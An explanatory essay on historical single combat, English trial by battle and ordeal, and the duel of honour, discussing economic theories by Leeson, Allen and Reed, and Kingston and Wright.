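Only a minority of recorded single combats in war were attempts to avoid a battle. These are easy to confuse with the rest, because both kinds might involve a formal challenge and a space set apart for the fight. The line between such combats and trial by battle has always been vague too, as van Creveld (2013) points out in *Trials by combat, tournaments, and duels*, and medieval writers sometimes used one term for very different events. To tell whether a combat was meant to replace a battle, it is useful to ask whether the armies had agreed beforehand to accept the result.

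The two sides had made no such agreement in the best-known Roman cases. Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (translated 1912) describes a Latin horseman named Geminus who challenged the son of the Roman consul Manlius in about 340 BC. Geminus wanted to show, before the armies met, how much better a Latin horseman was than a Roman. The young Manlius killed him and brought the spoils to his father. The consul wanted disciplined troops for the coming battle, so he had his son executed for fighting against orders.

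Romans fought single combats until at least 45 BC. The Greek historian Polybius wrote that many Romans had fought this way to decide a whole battle, but WEHOonline's *Has an Important Battle Ever Been Decided by Single Combat?* finds many stories of this and few documented cases.

The Muslim armies of the seventh century had trained duellists, the *mubarizun*, who fought the enemy's champions before the general advance. They were ordered to chase a beaten opponent no more than two-thirds of the way to the enemy line, in case the enemy cut them off. Polish armies had a similar custom, the *harce*, and *‘Harce’, or Single Combat before the Battle* mentions that such a duel sometimes decided the outcome without a battle. More often the armies fought anyway. A duel gave each army some idea of the other's quality, as display does among animals, but soldiers who had watched their champion die could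 seldom leave without a battle. Byzantine historians say that the emperor Heraclius killed the Persian general in single combat at Nineveh in 627. The Persians lost heart, and about six thousand of them died in the battle.

Other combats took place during a pause in a war and did not change its course. On 26 March 1351, thirty men fought thirty in Brittany, where two families were at war over the duchy. History Today's *The Combat of the Thirty* places the fight in a stalemate, when Jean de Beaumanoir, of the French-backed Blois party, challenged Robert Bemborough, of the English-backed Montfort party. Their followers had been raiding each other for years, and HistoryNet suggests that boredom may have played a part. Beaumanoir's men won and Bemborough died, but the Montfort party won the duchy in 1364. At Barletta in southern Italy in 1503, thirteen Italian knights in Spanish service beat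 thirteen Frenchmen, one of whom had insulted Italian courage. The war for Naples continued, and its decisive battle came that April. These knights fought for reputation, as the Plains warriors did when they counted coup.

Later retelling can also turn an ordinary death in battle into a duel. Thai tradition celebrates King Naresuan's victory over the Burmese crown prince in a duel on elephants in 1593. The historian Barend Jan Terwiel compared Asian and European sources and concluded in 2013 that no formal duel took place.

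### Kings who offered to fight

Late medieval kings often announced that they would settle a war by fighting a duel in person, but these duels repeatedly failed to take place. Johan Huizinga observed in *Verzamelde werken. Deel 5. Cultuurgeschiedenis 3* that the preparations could be splendid and detailed, and that the kings gave as their first motive the wish to avoid shedding Christian blood.

The most elaborate plan was for a combat over Sicily, which had rebelled against its king, Charles of Anjou, in 1282. Peter III of Aragon had taken the crown, and Charles accused him of wrongdoing and challenged him. On 30 December, according to the archive record by Cifuentes (2021), Charles formally accepted terms for a combat at Bordeaux on 1 June 1283. Each king would name six knights as judges, and the agreement provided for replacing any judge who fell ill. Because Charles was in his fifties,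 each king would bring a hundred knights to fight beside him, according to the history site World Encompassed. In the chronicle that Goodenough translates in *Chapter LXXIII*, a king who failed to appear would be guilty of treason.

The parties had fixed the day and the place but not the hour. Peter travelled in secret, reached Bordeaux early and rode to the empty field. He declared before the city's chief official that he had kept his promise and that Charles had not. Then he left quickly for the Spanish border. Charles had come with the king of France and, if the chroniclers' figures are right, 8,000 or 12,000 French knights. Charles accused Peter of failing to appear, and both kings claimed victory without having fought.

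*Battle of Malta (8 June 1283)*, a chapter in a 2019 book on Peter's admiral, calls the affair a ["chivalric charade"] in which neither king meant to fight and the French knights were there to ambush Peter.

The Pope opposed the duel too, and forbade Edward I of England, who ruled Bordeaux, to preside over it. *Battle of Malta (8 June 1283)* (2019) adds that Peter had ordered four galleys fitted out in secret before he left Sicily. Weapons and Warfare, however, calls the plan "not entirely insincere". The detailed terms don't show whether the plan was sincere, since a trap would also have needed convincing terms. The size of the French escort is better evidence, and suggests that Charles, at least, did not intend a fair fight. The war over Sicily lasted until 1302.

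A challenge could be useful even if nobody fought. It could draw an enemy away from the war, as this one drew Peter out of Sicily, and it put his reputation at risk. Strickland (2020), in *The Place of Battle in the Context of Civil War, c.1100*, argues that a ruler with a rival for his throne would seem to shrink from God's judgment if he kept avoiding major battles. A personal challenge let a king accuse his rival of this by letter.

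A king had less reason to go through with the duel, because he would be risking his own life instead of his soldiers', and the subjects he spared could not easily compensate him. The duel may therefore meet the entry condition for both countries but not for either king.

In July 1340, a few months after claiming the French crown, Edward III of England challenged Philip VI of France to single combat, a fight between a hundred men a side, or a full battle within ten days. Edward was 27 and Philip 47. Edward addressed the letter to "Philip of Valois", because calling him king would have conceded Philip's right to the crown. Philip answered that a letter had arrived for a Philip of Valois, and that he would not reply because it was not for him.

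## Trial by battle and trial by ordeal

Courts used trial by battle and trial by ordeal when they had too little evidence to decide a case. In a *trial by battle*, judges who could not tell which of two people owned a piece of land ordered a fight over it, usually between hired men. A king could refuse a challenge to single combat, but a landholder in twelfth-century England could not ignore one that came through a court. In a *trial by ordeal*, an accused person carried hot iron, reached into boiling water or was tied up and put into a pool, and a priest interpreted the result as God's verdict.

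### From writ to judgment

The Normans brought trial by battle to England after 1066, and until 1179 it was the main way of deciding who owned land. *Trial by Battle* (Leeson, 2011) describes the procedure, drawing partly on fuller records of later fights. A claimant, or *demandant*, bought a writ of right from the king, which ordered the current holder, or *tenant*, to come to court and defend the land. The demandant needed some sign that his claim was plausible, such as a charter or a witness who would swear to it. The law barred battles over land worth less than 50 pence and seems to have barred them between people of very different rank.

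In a case of 1198, Matthew, son of William, claimed woodland and other ground at Ellenthorpe as the dowry of his wife, Emma. He said he had held it in King Henry's time and had taken timber and pasture for pigs from it, worth 5 shillings and 4 pence. He offered to prove this through a freeman named Utling, or through another man if anything happened to Utling. Ralph of Wicherle and his wife, Beatrice, denied the claim and offered a freeman named Hugh of Floketon. The court ordered Utling and Hugh to fight when the judges next came to the district, and two men stood surety for each of them.

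In theory, the demandant's champion was a witness who had to swear that he, or his dead father, had seen the demandant's ancestor in possession of the land. In practice, many champions were professionals, and no party in a recorded land case seems to have objected to the other's champion only because he was hired. Judges stopped treating champions as witnesses in 1275.

Each champion showed he was ready by handing the judge a glove with a penny in every finger. On the day of the fight, he swore that his employer was in the right and that he had no charms hidden on his body. The men fought with small shields and short clubs, some tipped with horn. The demandant's champion could win by killing his opponent or by making him surrender by crying "craven". The fight began before noon, and the tenant's champion could also win by staying on his feet until the stars appeared, which let his employer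 keep the land.

Champions rarely died. The historian M. J. Russell, on whose work Leeson relies heavily, found only one land case in which a champion died. A losing champion who survived paid a £3 fine for perjury because he had sworn to the losing claim. He also became infamous, which barred him from ever again giving evidence in another person's case. The judges announced the winner's title in public, and the king ordered the sheriff to give him the land without delay.

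English land cases had a rule for draws, which the combat over Thyrea lacked, and a landholder who rejected the verdict would have had to defy the sheriff. Losers therefore accepted the verdict because the crown enforced it, even if the champions' fight had not changed their minds.

### The fight as an auction

Leeson defends trial by battle, which Montesquieu called "monstrous" and which economists who mentioned it treated as waste. If a court gives land to the wrong person today, someone who can make better use of it can usually buy it. A Norman landholder often needed the consent of his lord and his heirs before he could sell, because a sale might deprive the lord of some of the services he was owed and the heirs of their inheritance. Land therefore tended to stay with whoever the court gave it to. Leeson concludes that when judges could not identify the true owner, the next best thing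 was to give the land to whoever valued it more. They could not learn this by asking the two sides, because both would have exaggerated.

The two sides could less easily exaggerate what they spent on champions. In the thirteenth century the Abbot of Glastonbury agreed to pay Henry of Fernberg £20 in instalments, with the last instalment due if he struck his opponent even once. John of Smerill, evidently a lesser fighter, was to get £8 if he won and nothing if he failed to land a blow. Landholders could also hire good champions only to keep them from the other side. The Abbot of Meaux hired seven for a dispute over fishing rights, though only one could fight for him.

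Leeson models the trial as an *all-pay auction*, in which everyone pays their bid, win or lose. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so if the demandant spends d and the tenant spends t, the demandant wins with probability d/(d + t). If the land is worth v<sub>D</sub> to the demandant and v<sub>T</sub> to the tenant, the demandant chooses d to maximize v<sub>D</sub>d/(d + t) − d, and the tenant chooses t in the same way. In equilibrium, the demandant spends v<sub>D</sub>²v<sub>T</sub>/(v<sub>D</sub> + v<sub>T</sub>)² and the tenant spends v<sub>T</sub>²v<sub>D</sub>/(v<sub>D</sub> + v<sub>T</sub>)².

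Suppose the land is worth 60 to one side and 40 to the other. The first side spends 14.4 and the second spends 9.6, for a total of 24, and the first side wins 60% of the time.

An ordinary auction would always give the land to the right person, because the side that values it at 40 would drop out when the price reached 40. But whoever received that 40, whether the judge or the losing party, would have a reason to invent disputes over other people's land. Champions had a similar temptation, but in this example they shared only 24. Leeson adds the payments to the expected loss from giving the land to the wrong side, which for trial by battle is 8 (a four-in-ten chance of losing 20).

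| Value of the land to each side | Spending on champions | Chance that the higher valuer wins | Total cost of battle | Total cost of an ordinary auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 14.4 and 9.6 | 0.60 | 32 | 40 |
| 60 and 20 | 11.25 and 3.75 | 0.75 | 25 | 20 |

In this calculation, battle is cheaper whenever the lower value is more than half the higher one. The calculation measures harm by the money received, whoever receives it, and leaves out the champions' injuries.

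### Settling before the fight

Once each side knows which champion the other has hired, they have a fair idea of the odds and can settle without a fight. In the reign of Henry II, Juliana de Shobnall and Godfrey de Shobnall settled a dispute over half a hide of land after their champions had entered the arena. Juliana got one acre at once and 20 shillings. Godfrey kept the rest for life, after which it would pass to Juliana and her heirs.

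Another pair of champions fought until both sat down exhausted, and neither dared attack again. Their employers, a prior named Robert and a knight named Edward, agreed that Edward would keep the land and pay the prior 19 shillings a year. The prior could surely have got more if he had known that Edward's champion had gone blind during the fight.

Russell found 598 English cases between 1200 and 1250 that mention trial by battle. The parties formally committed to a fight in 226 of them, and champions fought in 123, about one in five of all the cases. Leeson takes this as evidence that most people settled. But some of the other cases may have ended without a fight because a party died or stayed away, and the records of other fights may be lost. The figures also mix land disputes with criminal prosecutions, and only 38 of the fights were certainly civil. When the parties made peace at the last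 moment, the judges sometimes had the champions exchange a few blows anyway to avoid disappointing the crowd.

These settlements are evidence that a threatened fight could produce a bargain. They are weaker evidence for the auction theory, because people settle most kinds of expensive lawsuit, including those in which nobody is bidding. They are also hard to reconcile with Leeson's starting point. If Juliana and Godfrey could divide their land, put a price on it and fix who would have it next, then the two people who most wanted it could trade it after all.

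### Rich litigants and missing records

Spending on champions depends on what people can afford as well as on what the land is worth to them. An abbot who could afford seven champions, for example, probably revealed little about how much he valued the fish by hiring them. Suppose one side values the land at 60 but can raise only 5, while the other values it at 40. The hired champions of the second side then win nearly two times in three if it makes its best reply, which is to spend about 9. Leeson answers that a poor litigant might borrow, or get help from a lord who wanted a productive tenant, and that the bar on battles between unequal ranks kept the worst mismatches out of court. He concedes that it is unclear whether anyone lent money for champions.

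There is too little evidence to test Leeson's central claim. The surviving records of champions' fees date from the thirteenth century, after the period he is explaining, and nobody knows what any piece of disputed land was worth to each side. Few people kept a champion permanently on call. Leeson infers from this that false claims were not rampant, but he acknowledges that many people may have been unable to afford a champion.

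In 1179 Henry II's Council of Windsor let tenants who did not want to fight ask for the *grand assize*, in which twelve knights of the county decided who had the better right. Most tenants chose it. Leeson connects the change with the rules on selling land, which loosened between about 1175 and 1200. He argues that once land could change hands more freely, a court's mistake mattered less, and the costly auction of trial by battle was no longer worth holding.

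The dates fit loosely, since the grand assize came early in that period and much of the loosening may have come after it. The assize also makes it doubtful that judges had ever needed the auction. If twelve local knights could say in 1180 who had the better right to a field, their fathers could probably have done so in 1150, and courts had used jury-like panels in a few earlier cases. The tenants' preference is clearer. Before 1179 they fought because the court ordered it, but once they could refuse, most did. For many of them, the entry condition had probably never held when the alternative was a jury.

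### Fire, water and belief

English courts used the ordeal almost entirely for crimes such as murror, robbery and arson. They turned to it when the accused had not confessed, no reliable witness had come forward, and the court would not accept the accused's own oath. A court might refuse the oath of a foreigner, an unfree person or someone with a bad reputation. For the ordeal of hot iron, a tenth-century English law required the accused to carry the iron a distance of nine of his own feet. The priest bandaged and sealed the hand, then checked on the third day whether it was "clean or foul". In the ordeal of cold water, the accused counted as innocent if he sank and guilty if he floated.

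*Ordeals* (Leeson, 2012) argues that trials by ordeal told the guilty from the innocent because people believed in them. In its example, a man named Frithogar is accused by his neighbour of stealing an animal. If he is guilty, he expects God to let the hot water scald him and expects to pay a heavy fine as well, so he does better to confess or pay the neighbour off. If he is innocent, he expects a miracle and accepts the ordeal. The priest can therefore infer that anyone who accepts is innocent, so he makes sure the water is not too hot.

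Priests had plenty of chances to manipulate the hot-iron ordeal. The English instructions left the priest alone in the church with the accused and the fire. The iron had to lie on the coals, which nobody could stoke, until the priest finished his last prayer. Onlookers stood along the walls. The priest sprinkled the hand with holy water just before the accused took the iron, and he decided afterwards what counted as clean. Pilarczyk (1996), in *Between a Rock and a Hot Place*, also found room for manipulation at several points and judged the ordeal largely rational for its time.

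If everyone passed, people would suspect a trick, and the guilty would start to volunteer. Leeson accepts that priests therefore had to fail some of those who came forward. Suppose the accused loses 100 if he fails and 40 if he settles, and he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that God decides the result. Otherwise the priest decides, and fails one person in five. A guilty man expects to lose 44 by accepting the ordeal (30 from God and 14 from the priest), so he settles. An innocent man expects to lose only 14, so he accepts. If priests failed nobody, the guilty man's expected loss would fall to 30 and he would accept the ordeal too. To deter him, they must fail at least one in seven of the people who accept, all of whom they believe to be innocent. They can let everyone pass only if he puts the chance that God decides at 40 per cent or more.

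Mistaken verdicts could come to light. One man failed the ordeal and was hanged for murder, and a few weeks later his supposed victim came home.

### Who passed at Várad

The best figures come from Hungary, where the law allowed ordeals at only fifteen to twenty cathedrals and large churches, according to the publisher Arcanum. The clergy at one of them, in Várad (now Oradea in Romania), kept a register between 1208 and 1235. Leeson, drawing on earlier scholars' analyses, reports 308 ordeal cases in it. The parties settled or the accuser withdrew in 100 of them. In the remaining 208, the accused passed 130 times, or 62.5 per cent.

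Makó Lupescu (1999), in *The Trial by Hot Iron Ceremony*, counted 345 hot-iron cases in the same register and tallied the results by person. The church cleared 222 people, 69 per cent of those who got a verdict, and found 101 guilty. Three more disappeared after carrying the iron. The register has entries for only fourteen of the years it spans and is incomplete even for those.

The two counts differ, but in both, well over half of the accused passed a test that sounds impossible. Leeson infers that the iron was not very hot. Some hands may also have been burned but healing cleanly, since the priest judged the wound on the third day.

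Leeson's theory has more trouble explaining the failures. If the ordeal had sorted people perfectly, all 101 people found guilty at Várad would have been innocent, condemned by priests to keep up appearances. More likely, some guilty people took the risk, and Leeson allows that the sorting was imperfect. A story by Caesarius of Heisterbach, recounted in Larson's *Playing with Fire*, suggests one reason they might have done so. A fisherman known for sleeping with a woman outside marriage confesses to a priest, who tells him that he can carry the iron without fear as long as he never sins again. The fisherman believes in the ordeal and passes it even though he is guilty.

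The theory also requires that most people who avoided the ordeal were guilty, which nobody can now check. Makó Lupescu counted 61 cases in which the parties settled, 29 in which someone failed to appear and 26 that ended in a confession or withdrawal. In one of these, from 1220, a man named Saden was ready to carry the iron in a dispute over an ox. His opponent then gave up and said he had taken the animal because he mistook it for his own. This is close to what Leeson would predict, except that the man who backed down was not the one facing the ordeal.

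But people had other reasons to settle. The church charged two *penza*, or 60 to 80 pennies, for the hot-iron ordeal at a time when few people had ready cash, so an innocent man might have settled because he couldn't pay. Mediators also worked to keep disputes from reaching the ordeal, and Makó Lupescu thinks they may account for the many reconciliations in the register.

The accused did not always carry the iron themselves. A man named Scegen carried it for his daughter and failed, while Simon carried it for his sick brother, Fileka, and passed. Makó Lupescu found stand-ins in 32 cases, about one in eleven. Leeson calls the practice infrequent and says it makes no difference, because a guilty person would still expect to be convicted. But using a stand-in removes the fear of being burned, which is a large part of why the guilty were expected to avoid the ordeal.

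### Mercy, consensus or proof

English royal records from 1194 to 1219 give the results of only 19 ordeals, of which the accused passed 17. Margaret Kerr and two colleagues, who collected these cases, thought the courts were being merciful. Judges sent nearly all the men to cold water, where sinking meant passing, and all seven women in one set of records to hot iron. Lean men sink about 80 per cent of the time and lean women only 40 per cent, so the choice helped both to pass. Leeson takes the same pattern as a sign that judges wanted to clear people who had shown their innocence by coming forward for the ordeal. High acquittal rates fit both explanations, and telling them apart would require knowing who was guilty.

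Other historians, including Peter Brown, have thought that the ordeal helped a community reach agreement. A half-healed hand could be interpreted either way, so the priest could give the verdict that the neighbours were ready to accept. The mediators and reconciliations at Várad fit this view fairly well, and it does not require the accused to sort themselves by guilt or innocence.

Robert Bartlett, whose history of the ordeal Leeson often cites, gives more weight to religion. In his account, courts used the ordeal only when they could learn the truth in no other way, and they asked God because they thought he would answer. Bartlett also wrote that a Christian rite would have meant little for non-Christians, and Charlemagne's laws let Jews clear themselves by oath and witnesses instead. Leeson counts this exemption as support for his theory, since the ordeal could not sort people who did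 not believe in it. But a judge who sincerely believed in the ordeal and had never thought about sorting would have had just as much reason to exempt Jews.

### How both came to an end

In the twelfth century, church scholars began to examine the ordeal's authority and found little in the Bible to support it. It also seemed to break the command not to tempt God, because it demanded a miracle on request. Some priests had already stopped taking part, and Pope Innocent III complained that secular officials were fining them for refusing. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council forbade clergy to bless the water or the iron and repeated earlier bans on judicial duels.

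Denmark abolished the ordeal in 1216, England in 1219 and Scotland in 1230. It lasted longer where priests ignored the Church's ban on taking part, as in Hungary, where the last hot-iron case at Várad dates from 1234. Juries replaced it in England, and inquisitorial courts replaced it on the Continent. Rulers could have continued the ordeal without priests, but hardly any did. This is good evidence that the ordeal depended on belief, as both Leeson and Bartlett hold, but it doesn't show that belief made the verdicts accurate.

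Judicial combat survived the same council because two men could fight without a blessing. It was rare in land cases by 1300, but criminal combats continued in England until the mid-fifteenth century. Private duels, which no court had ordered, went on much longer.

Trial by battle was still legal in England in 1817, when Abraham Thornton threw down a glove in court and demanded it. A jury had acquitted him of murdering a young woman named Mary Ashford, but her brother William had brought a second, private prosecution, which the law still allowed. In *Ashford v Thornton* (1818), the court of King's Bench ruled that Thornton was entitled to trial by battle. One of the judges remarked that anyone who brought such a prosecution had to be willing to stake his life on it. William Ashford was unwilling to fight, so Thornton went free. Parliament abolished private murder prosecutions and trial by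 battle in 1819.

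## The duel of honour

A duel of honour was a private fight, arranged in advance, between two men of similar rank after one had insulted the other. No court had ordered it, and it was illegal in most countries. The custom began in Italy and spread through France to much of Europe in the sixteenth century. A duellist wanted to show that he would rather risk his life than let people think him a liar or a coward, and the winner gained no land or money.

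### The Irish code of 1777

Gentlemen from five Irish counties drew up the best-known duelling rules at Clonmel, in Tipperary, in the summer of 1777. According to PBS's *Code Duello*, duellists in England and on the Continent generally followed them with slight variations, and Americans followed the main ones.

A man who thought himself insulted sent a friend, called his *second*, to ask for an explanation or an apology. The other man named a second too, and the code required both seconds to try to reconcile the two men before a fight. The code also discouraged challenges at night, so that tempers could cool. If the seconds failed, the challenged man chose the ground and the weapons, though a challenger who gave his word that he was no swordsman could refuse swords. The challenger chose the distance, and the seconds decided when and how the men would fire. The seconds normally loaded the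 pistols in front of each other.

Much of the code concerned apologies. *The Twenty-Six Commandments*, a reprint of the rules, gives an example in which A calls B impertinent and B replies that A is lying. A must apologise first because he gave the first offence, even if the retort was worse. After one exchange of shots, B may explain his retort away. If they would rather fight on, they must fire two shots each before B explains. A man who had struck another could not make amends with words alone. He had to hand over a cane for use on his own back while he begged pardon, ask pardon after three exchanges of shots, or keep firing until someone was disabled. The code matched insults to numbers of shots, somewhat as King Æthelberht's law had set payments in shillings for injuries.

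Only a few of these rules made the shooting safer. A misfire counted as a shot, and a wound that made a man's hand shake ended the duel for that day. Other rules kept it dangerous. Once the men had taken their positions, neither could apologise until they had exchanged fire, and the code banned firing in the air as "children's play". The rules did more to end the quarrel. A fixed order of apologies saved the men from arguing over who was more to blame, and nobody could call a man cowardly for apologising when he had just let someone shoot at him.

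John Lyde Wilson, a former governor of South Carolina, first saw the Irish rules when his own code was already in press. He wrote in *The Code Duello* that duelling rules had become much milder since 1777.

### Swords and pistols in London

*The taming of the duel* (Shoemaker, 2002) analysed surviving accounts of duels fought in and around London from 1660 to 1830. *Controlling Street Violence & Learning from the Demise of Duelling* (Corfield) puts the total at 236. More than a fifth of the men who fought with swords died, and another quarter were wounded. After pistols replaced swords in the later eighteenth century, the risk of death fell to roughly 7 per cent, although almost a third of duellists still came to some harm. The true rates were probably lower for both weapons, because duels in which nobody was hurt were less likely to be recorded.

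Pistols were becoming more accurate, so the fall in deaths owed little to the technology. Samuel Stanton, an army lieutenant who wrote a guide to duelling, put the odds at five to one that even a poor shot would hit his opponent if he could aim deliberately. But convention required a duellist to point his pistol at the ground until just before he fired, then aim for only a moment or two. Pistols with rifled barrels were considered bad form. Early duellists had often fired in turn, but by the end of the century most experts recommended firing together when someone dropped a handkerchief, because both men then had to watch the handkerchief. Ten paces was a typical distance. In an early pistol duel in 1711, Richard Thornhill and Sir Cholmley Deering had fired from so close that one account has their pistols almost touching, and Deering died.

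These habits also made the odds more equal. Two swordsmen were rarely equally good, and by the later eighteenth century many gentlemen no longer carried a sword or knew how to use one. A pistol took little time to learn, and men were not supposed to practise beforehand. The outcome was therefore close to random, though a man still needed some courage to take part.

The seconds' role also changed. In the seventeenth century they often joined the fight. When the Duke of Buckingham fought Lord Shrewsbury in 1668, each brought two companions. All six men were wounded, and two died. A century later the seconds' main job was to make peace, and in a pistol duel they could intervene after each exchange of shots. In 72 of the 78 duels for which Shoemaker had the number of shots, the men fired only once or twice. When William Pitt, the prime minister, fought the politician George Tierney in 1798, each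 fired twice, and Pitt aimed his second shot into the air. The seconds then insisted that honour was satisfied. Some seconds secretly loaded the pistols with too little powder, or with no ball.

A pistol duel could end without a loser, which made the result unusually easy to accept. Lord Talbot challenged the journalist John Wilkes in 1762 because Wilkes refused to say whether he had written an attack on him. Both men fired and missed. Wilkes then admitted that he had written it and, according to Wilkes, Talbot praised his courage. Each had shown that he was not afraid, so neither had a reason to demand a second duel.

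A duel settled a quarrel only between the men who fought it. Colonel Harvey Aston, serving in India, had criticised a Major Picton in a private letter. When they duelled, Picton's pistol misfired, Aston fired into the air, and they shook hands. Another major, Allen, then challenged Aston over the same affair and fatally wounded him.

Duels also seem to have become more common as they became less deadly. Corfield gives an average of 4.5 a year in London between 1776 and 1800, compared with fewer than 1.5 over the whole period from 1660. Shoemaker's sources are much fuller for the later years, so the real increase was smaller and may have been slight. But he suggests that the lower death rate helped the custom to flourish, which would be a case of moral hazard.

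### First blood in France

Duelling flourished in France long after the British had given it up. The historian Robert Nye estimated that the French fought at least 200 duels a year in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. Only a few were fatal, and Mark Twain joked that French duels were dangerous because the duellists might catch cold outdoors. Many of the duellists were politicians and journalists. Most fought with swords and stopped when a doctor judged that a wound had put one of them at a disadvantage. In an 1888 duel, the prime minister, Charles Floquet, who was nearly sixty, stabbed General Georges Boulanger in the neck, but Boulanger recovered.

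London duellists had made fighting safer by giving up swords, while the French made it safer by changing when a sword fight stopped. Low death rates therefore depended more on the stopping rule than on the weapon.

Ahn, Shea and Sandford (2023), in *Lethality and deterrence in affairs of honor*, studied duelling in the American South before the Civil War, using a mathematical model and a collection of newspaper reports. In their model, a fairly high risk of death can discourage libel so well that few men die, but duelling stops working if the risk is too high. Bates College's *Those infamous 1800s pistol duels* (2024) reports that they also suggest duels might lose public acceptance if they were too safe. The French evidence only partly fits these ideas. Duelling remained respectable in France until the First World War, despite the jokes and a very low death rate. But French newspapers were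 also full of insults, which suggests that the fear of a harmless duel did little to restrain anyone. The American reports can't settle how well more dangerous duels worked, because they don't include the insults that people were afraid to print.

### Enforcement, screening and credit

In *The Duel*, Schwartz, Baxter and Ryan (1984) gave an economic explanation of why sensible men took such risks. They saw duelling as an efficient way to enforce good conduct where courts offered no remedy for an insult, because a man who might have to fight for his words would choose them more carefully. The weakness of this explanation is that a duel endangers the victim as much as the offender. If each has a 7 per cent chance of dying, the victim will issue a challenge only if ignoring the insult would be worse for him than taking that risk, which depends on how his peers would treat him afterwards.

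In *The Duel of Honor*, Allen and Reed (2006) argued that duelling screened for *social capital*, the connections and standing that a man had built up among his peers and would lose by cheating them. Political dealings among the elite relied on social capital, but nobody could observe it directly. Suppose refusing a duel leads to exclusion from elite society, a loss of 50 for a well-connected man and 10 for an outsider with few connections. If the expected loss from fighting is 21, only the well-connected man will fight, so accepting a challenge shows that he has a lot to lose. If the expected loss falls to 7, both will fight, and accepting a challenge no longer distinguishes them.

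Kingston and Wright (2010) argue in *The Deadliest of Games* that gentlemen in the American South fought duels to protect their access to credit. Planters owned land and slaves that they could not sell quickly, and much of their debt was repayable on demand. They borrowed on their reputations, so an accusation of lying could lead all their creditors to ask for their money at once. Kingston and Wright argue that seemingly trivial insults were therefore serious, because pulling a man's nose meant calling him a liar. In their model, players meet repeatedly in random pairs, and each has to fight to keep his credit and standing. Even a planter who would have preferred a world without duels would lose both by refusing a challenge.

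The explanations have different implications for who duelled, with what weapons, and when they should have stopped:

| Explanation | Weapons | Duellists | End of duelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues: enforcement | Dangerous enough to make people careful | People who had no legal remedy for insults | Courts begin to protect reputations |
| Allen and Reed: screening | Dangerous, but with little advantage for skill | Elites who relied on trust and patronage | Appointments come to depend on merit |
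| Kingston and Wright: credit | Dangerous enough to make fighting a costly signal | People who borrowed on their reputations | Banks lend on the basis of accounts |

The choice of weapons gives little reason to prefer one of the three explanations over the others. Any of them could explain why duellists wanted equal odds, since a master swordsman could otherwise insult people, pass the screen or cheat his creditors at little risk. The mild French duel is hard to explain under all three, particularly screening.

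The kinds of people who duelled count against credit as a general explanation. Merchants and bankers lived by credit, but few of them duelled in London, where most duellists came from the nobility, the gentry and the armed forces. Army officers had a simpler reason to fight, because they had to lead men into battle and fellow officers refused to speak to one who had declined a challenge, except on duty. Kingston and Wright also guess that only about half of duellists survived, while more than nine in ten did in the pistol duels Shoemaker studied. If the risk were as high as Kingston and Wright guess, only a very large loss of credit would make fighting worthwhile.

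The credit explanation fits the decline of duelling well in America, where the custom faded in the North as banks spread and persisted in the South. It fits Britain poorly, since London had some of the most developed credit markets in the world when its recorded duels peaked. The screening explanation has the wrong timing for Britain, because duelling collapsed there in the 1840s, but competitive examinations for the civil service began only in 1855 and officers could buy their commissions until 1871. Better legal remedies fit Britain more closely. Gentlemen increasingly took insults to court in the late eighteenth century, and Shoemaker includes a change in libel law among the short-term causes of the collapse. He also stresses causes outside all three models, especially a growing distaste for violence and a belief that honour was a matter of conscience.

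### Brawls prevented and duels created

Early duels probably replaced worse violence. Kelly, in *The Duel in Irish History*, describes seventeenth-century Irish encounters in which the principals brought armed retainers and several people died. Allowing only the two principals to fight, while their seconds watched, reduced the danger to everyone else. Edward Muir found that sixteenth-century nobles in Friuli, in north-eastern Italy, gradually gave up vendettas between families in favour of duels. Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei (2013), in *Dueling for Honor and Identity Economics*, regard duelling as one of the best indicators of a society's passage from anarchy to order.

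Even then, it is uncertain whether duelling saved lives. French writers in the time of Henri IV, around 1600, claimed that duels had killed thousands of noblemen within about twenty years. They may have exaggerated, but nobody has shown that feuds and brawls would have killed as many noblemen in the absence of duelling.

The code itself produced many later duels. In 1779 William Adam took offence at a speech by Charles James Fox in the House of Commons. Adam accepted Fox's assurance that he had meant no insult, but Adam's friends were not satisfied, so Adam demanded a published statement. Fox refused, and they fought. Shoemaker also describes two friends, both attorneys, who exchanged rude words while drinking and then fought because they feared what people would say if they didn't.

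The duel between two American congressmen, Jonathan Cilley and William Graves, is an even clearer case, because their only quarrel arose from the rules of honour. Graves had tried to deliver a note from a newspaper editor whom Cilley had accused of corruption. Cilley declined to take it, saying that he meant no disrespect to Graves, but Graves felt that the refusal reflected on his honour. They fought near Washington in February 1838, with rifles at eighty paces. Both missed twice, and between shots their seconds tried and failed to settle the dispute. Graves killed Cilley with his third shot.

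Some duels ended long political quarrels. Secretary of State Henry Clay and Senator John Randolph fought so ineptly in 1826 that neither was hurt, and Bates College credits the duel with ending their dispute. But duels could also spread a quarrel. In 1813 Andrew Jackson, the future president, acted as a second in a duel that left Jesse Benton with an embarrassing wound. Jesse's brother Thomas blamed Jackson, and the three brawled in a Nashville hotel, where Jackson was shot and nearly lost his arm. In London, one insult in a playhouse led to a court case, a duel, a brawl and at least two more court cases.

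Onlookers sometimes tried harder than the duellists to prevent bloodshed. When two Americans met to duel in Hyde Park early one summer morning, about ten people were bathing in the Serpentine. One of them, a servant, put on his shirt and ran to stop the duel, and several others ran over naked. They arrived too late to save one of the duellists.

Duelling seems to have contained fights at first and later to have caused many that would not otherwise have happened. Without duels, a sixteenth-century nobleman might well have sent armed men after his enemy, whereas Adam, who had already accepted Fox's explanation, would probably have gone home.

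### The collapse in Britain

Britain's elite abandoned duelling quickly. As late as 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel at Battersea over the bill to give Catholics political rights. In 1843 Lieutenant Alexander Munro killed his brother-in-law, Colonel David Fawcett, in a duel in north London, and the government refused Fawcett's widow a pension. The following year it revised the Articles of War, the army's disciplinary rules, to declare that honourable men could offer and accept apologies. Two French exiles fought the last recorded duel in England in 1852.

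Laws against duelling had existed for centuries, but juries and judges had seldom punished a duellist who followed the rules. The Victorian Web attributes the decline more to public pressure than to legal action or the threat of it. The pension rule mattered partly because it let an officer refuse a challenge out of concern for his wife, without disgrace. Shoemaker quotes the historian Antony Simpson, who was struck by how quickly men of all classes took this chance and inferred that many had long disliked duelling without acting on it.

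That is what one would expect if the fear of shame had trapped them. *The Deadliest of Games* models the decision to fight as depending on the harm expected from a duel, the harm from shame and the value of courage. Suppose, leaving courage aside, that the expected harm from a duel is 21 and the harm from refusing one is 30 if all of a man's peers despise him for it, and proportionally less if fewer do. He will fight if more than 70 per cent of them would despise him for refusing. Below that level he does better to refuse, and each refusal makes the next one less shameful, so the custom can disappear within a few years.

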